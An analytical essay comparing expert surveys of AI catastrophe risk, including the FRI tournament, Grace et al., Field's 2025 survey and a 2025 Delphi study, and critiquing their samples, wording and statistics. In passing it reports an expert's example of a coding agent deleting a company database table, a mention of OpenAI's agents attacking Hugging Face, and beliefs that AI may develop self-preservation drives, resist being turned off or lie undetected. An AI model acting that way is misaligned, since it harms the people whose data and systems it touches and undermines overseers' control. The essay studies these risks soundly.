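In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The gap stayed wide even though participants debated for months and could win prizes for persuasive arguments.

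Tournament participants who knew more about AI seemed to worry more, but this may partly reflect selection, since people who think a risk is negligible seldom become specialists in it. The difference was mostly between people who study AI risk and people who are good at forecasting, and McCluskey noticed hardly anyone in the tournament with real expertise in machine learning. The gap is therefore weak evidence of what people who build networks think.

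The institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Much of their dispute was about this century. When the question covered a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

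In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those they contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad. About two-thirds still thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

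Only 20% of the same researchers thought it more likely than not that users of leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

A large share of the field took long-term AGI risk seriously in 2023, though the people who answered the survey may have been more worried than those who did not. The survey can't show whether knowledge reduces worry, because nearly everyone who answered was an expert. Testing this would require measuring how much each respondent knows and comparing it with how much they worry.

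### Field's survey of 111 experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured both. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Only 87 reached the last third of the survey.

About two-thirds of respondents were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Safety researchers made up 9.3%. The published percentages are only possible if 86 of the 111 respondents answered the question about their work, which makes eight safety researchers. However, their average scores are only possible with seven. Most of these researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

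Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the average score for six of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
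| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed from the other groups on nearly every row, while academics and industry engineers gave similar answers. Engineers were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but the gap was 0.3 points and only about 14 engineers answered, so it could easily be due to chance.

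Safety researchers were more worried, but the second row shows that they also had more faith in current methods. The disagreement was therefore partly a technical one about what neural networks can become. Only 27% of all respondents agreed that existing methods could produce AGI. Similarly, in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a society for AI researchers, 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Both surveys came before the 2026 results in mathematics and software, and some respondents would probably answer differently now.

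Field describes two clusters of belief, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tend to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built. Field links this to Steinhardt's distinction between engineering and philosophical approaches. The pattern could also arise because people who want a technology dismiss its dangers more easily, or because people who see no danger have no reason to wait.

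### Do the calm experts know less about safety?

To measure knowledge, Field asked how well respondents knew eight terms. Four came from research on AI safety:

- the alignment problem
- scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors
- instrumental convergence
- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

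People who knew more of this vocabulary worried more. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" correlated at −0.23 with agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Those who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals (29% compared with 41%).

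Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between familiarity and people's answers was −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in those answers. With around 100 respondents, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4.

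The seven safety researchers could also have produced most of the correlation. If they rated their familiarity with the term 2.5 points higher than everyone else did on the five-step scale, which is a guess, and familiarity and worry were unrelated among everyone else, the correlation for the whole sample would still be between about −0.15 and −0.2. The sample is small enough for seven very worried people who know the term to have that effect.

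The 15% has the same problem. Between 20 and 26 people knew scalable oversight well, depending on how many answered, so only three or four of them agreed that people can always turn AIs off. None of the seven safety researchers agreed, since their average of 1.29 is too low for even one to have done so. If all seven knew the term, a little over a fifth of the other 13 to 19 people who knew it agreed. That is still below 41%, but two to four different answers would have eliminated the difference.

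Even a solid correlation would not show whether reading about instrumental convergence makes people worry or worried people seek out such reading. It also would not show whether the claims about AGI risk are true, because in most fields, including astrology, people who know the vocabulary tend to believe the claims.

One part of the survey bears on whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts and asked the same questions before and after. Three were warnings about the dangers of technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have changed some minds. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but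 Field could not distinguish the change from chance. This is weak evidence against Field's explanation, because each text took under five minutes to read and only about 22 people saw each one.

About half of respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop self-preservation drives, although 63% had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the term for the argument behind that prediction.

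The abstract of Field's survey paper understates how many experts knew of instrumental convergence. It says that only 21% "had heard of" the concept, but in the body of the paper 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, plus however many of the 63% recognised the name. Field makes the same mistake in the discussion, where he gives 8% as the share who had heard of coherent extrapolated volition. The error in the abstract matters because that is the part people quote.

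### Do the worried experts know less about networks?

Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning concepts. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to supporting the original claim, but the four terms he used have very little to do with neural networks.

All respondents knew "machine learning algorithms", and all but 2% knew logistic regression, the formula behind a probe, so only the other two terms could separate people who know a lot from people who know a little. Empirical risk minimization, which was unfamiliar to 43%, means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. Anyone who trains a network does roughly this, but they may not know the name, which comes from classical learning theory. Markov random fields, which 41% did not know, model which variables depend directly on one another. They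 were popular in image processing before deep learning replaced them there.

Even someone who trains transformers for a living could know neither term, and knowing both doesn't require having trained one. Field did not ask about backpropagation, scaling laws, reinforcement learning or interpretability. Respondents who did badly on his list were probably younger or had not taken a theory course, as is true of many people on safety fellowships.

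A better test would ask factual questions about how current models work, such as what post-training changes or what a failed probe shows. It would also need to include many more safety researchers, as well as machine learning researchers who had not chosen to answer a survey about AI risk.

Self-selection affects every figure Field reports. In his survey, 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If people who held that view were twice as likely to answer the email as those who didn't, the true share among those he contacted was about 63%. If they were three times as likely, it was about 53%. Self-selection could also create a link between knowledge and worry where none exists. A sceptic who has read the safety literature and found it silly has little reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about it. If such people don't respond,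 knowing the literature will appear to go with being worried.

Field's respondents disagreed widely when he asked them, in an optional question, for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One wrote that people rule it out as impossible, and another wrote that the current approach does not lead to general AI. A third thought the mistake was to expect rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", which is close to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. All three presumably know about neural networks.

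### Opacity and misalignment as separate risks

Field did not ask whether opacity or AGI deserves more concern. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it lists "lack of transparency or interpretability" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" as two of 24 separate risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, members see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own.

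The panel's 272 experts, from 37 countries, answered between September and November 2025. They considered harms over the following five years in two scenarios, one where companies and governments carry on as they are and one where they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

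On average, experts gave misalignment a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if people make extra efforts. This was eight points lower than their estimate without new measures, which was therefore about 17%. With the extra efforts, the estimate for transparency was between 5% and 10%, because every risk stayed at or above 5% and transparency was not among the five that stayed above 10%. It could be higher or lower than the 9% for misalignment.

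Neither risk was among the five with the highest average severity, which were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. These five nearly tied, with scores from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale.

Experts gave false information a higher average severity than misalignment but a smaller chance of catastrophe, 12.8% compared with about 17%. They must therefore have put more weight both on misalignment doing little harm and on it doing enormous harm, a split the average doesn't show. Some argued that AI systems have no goals of their own, and others that failure would come quickly and be very hard to contain. One expected a growing number of narrow systems, each optimising something like profit, to cause many small misalignments instead of one large one.

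The disagreement also depends on what experts count as misalignment. One expert counted a coding agent that deletes a table from a company's database while carrying out a subtask it set itself, and imagined the same mistake being made with the records of American air passengers. Another doubted that any AI tool was yet advanced enough to create its own goals. Both wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

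Experts in transparency disagreed about whether opacity is a risk at all. One wrote that a lack of transparency has no meaningful implications for society "in itself", because other risks on the list already capture its bad effects. Another called transparency and misalignment "strictly connected", since without interpretability nobody can tell whether a model is lying. These views are largely compatible, because both describe opacity as concealing other harms. An expert who counts a hidden goal under misalignment has nothing left to count under transparency, so the transparency score partly reflects which risk experts counted the harm under.

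A third expert treated opacity itself as a harm and cited the Boeing crashes, blaming them on AI. The flight-control software involved was ordinary code written by engineers, and its reliance on a single sensor led to the crashes. Pilots had not been told how it worked, so the case is an example of opacity, but not of opacity in neural networks.

### Who rated what

Saeri and colleagues had 272 experts rate only the risks they claimed to know about. Of the experts, 163 claimed to know about transparency, the most for any risk, and 125 about misalignment. Environmental harm had the fewest, at 34. The transparency and misalignment groups must overlap, but perhaps by as few as 16 people.

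Comparing the scores for two risks therefore also means comparing two groups of people. Suppose half of a panel gives every risk a 30% chance of catastrophe and the other half gives every risk 5%. If members of the more worried half make up 60% of the people who rate misalignment but 30% of those who rate transparency, misalignment will average 20% and transparency 12.5%, even though nobody on the panel thinks one risk is worse than the other. Researchers could remove this effect by comparing only the scores from people who rated both risks.

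For one question, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%). Transparency was not in the top five, although more than half the panel claimed to know about it. This is fair evidence that people who study opacity don't usually consider it AI's worst problem over five years. Some may still consider it important as a cause of the problems they chose.

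The panel included too few people who build networks to show whether they worry less. Nearly all its members had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and about 4% of those who named an employer worked at a leading AI company. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that members may also have been unusually worried about the subjects they had chosen to study.

The study's answers are also not 272 separate judgements, because the experts read one another's reasons, along with AI-written summaries of them, and some changed their scores as a result. One expert wrote that after reading others' comments, they had updated their score for competition between developers because severe harms could be traced back to it. Delphi studies are designed to encourage such changes, which can correct misunderstandings but make the answers less independent.

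The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if nothing changes. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining these figures, as readers of the press coverage might, because the categories overlap and may affect one another. For example, an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, describes the results as things that experts think are "worth paying attention to now", not as predictions.

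### How the wording changes the number

Surveys that report a p(doom) measure different things, though people often compare their results directly. The table shows what respondents to each survey estimated. All the answers are medians except the last, which is an average.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning authors, 2023 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | 5% |
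| Machine learning authors, 2023 | People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 | 2.1% |
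| Delphi experts in misalignment, 2025 | Misalignment causes a million deaths, a $100 billion loss or comparable harm by 2030 | About 17% |

The first two rows cannot both be right. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. Grace and colleagues put the two questions to different random groups, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers, not within any individual's. Mentioning a specific mechanism probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

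Wording had an even larger effect on their forecasts of when AI would overtake people. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey a year before, so even answers to the same question go out of date quickly.

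The Delphi figure is the highest in the table mainly because its threshold is so much lower. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of annual world output. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the listed risks already did more damage than that each year. One expert doubted that any amount of spending could keep the cost of AI misinformation below $100 billion over five years. The 2022 tournament's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined as about 800 million deaths, were between 0.01% and 0.35%, which is consistent with the Delphi figure.

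It also matters whether a survey reports a median or an average. On the first question in the table, the machine learning authors' median was 5% but their average was about 16%, because a minority gave very high probabilities. A headline that uses the average therefore reports a figure about three times the median. The choice of question can have a similar effect. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Those people may think that the risk is real but that public discussion exaggerates it, and a survey that asked only one of the questions would have misrepresented their view.

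Very small probabilities are the hardest to estimate, because most people have little practice with them. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public about extinction. When it gave them examples of other very unlikely events for comparison, the typical estimate for AI fell from a few per cent to a tiny fraction of one per cent. Nobody has shown that machine learning researchers' estimates are free of this effect. Their medians of 5% and 10% are also round numbers that people tend to give when they think something is unlikely but would not rule it out.
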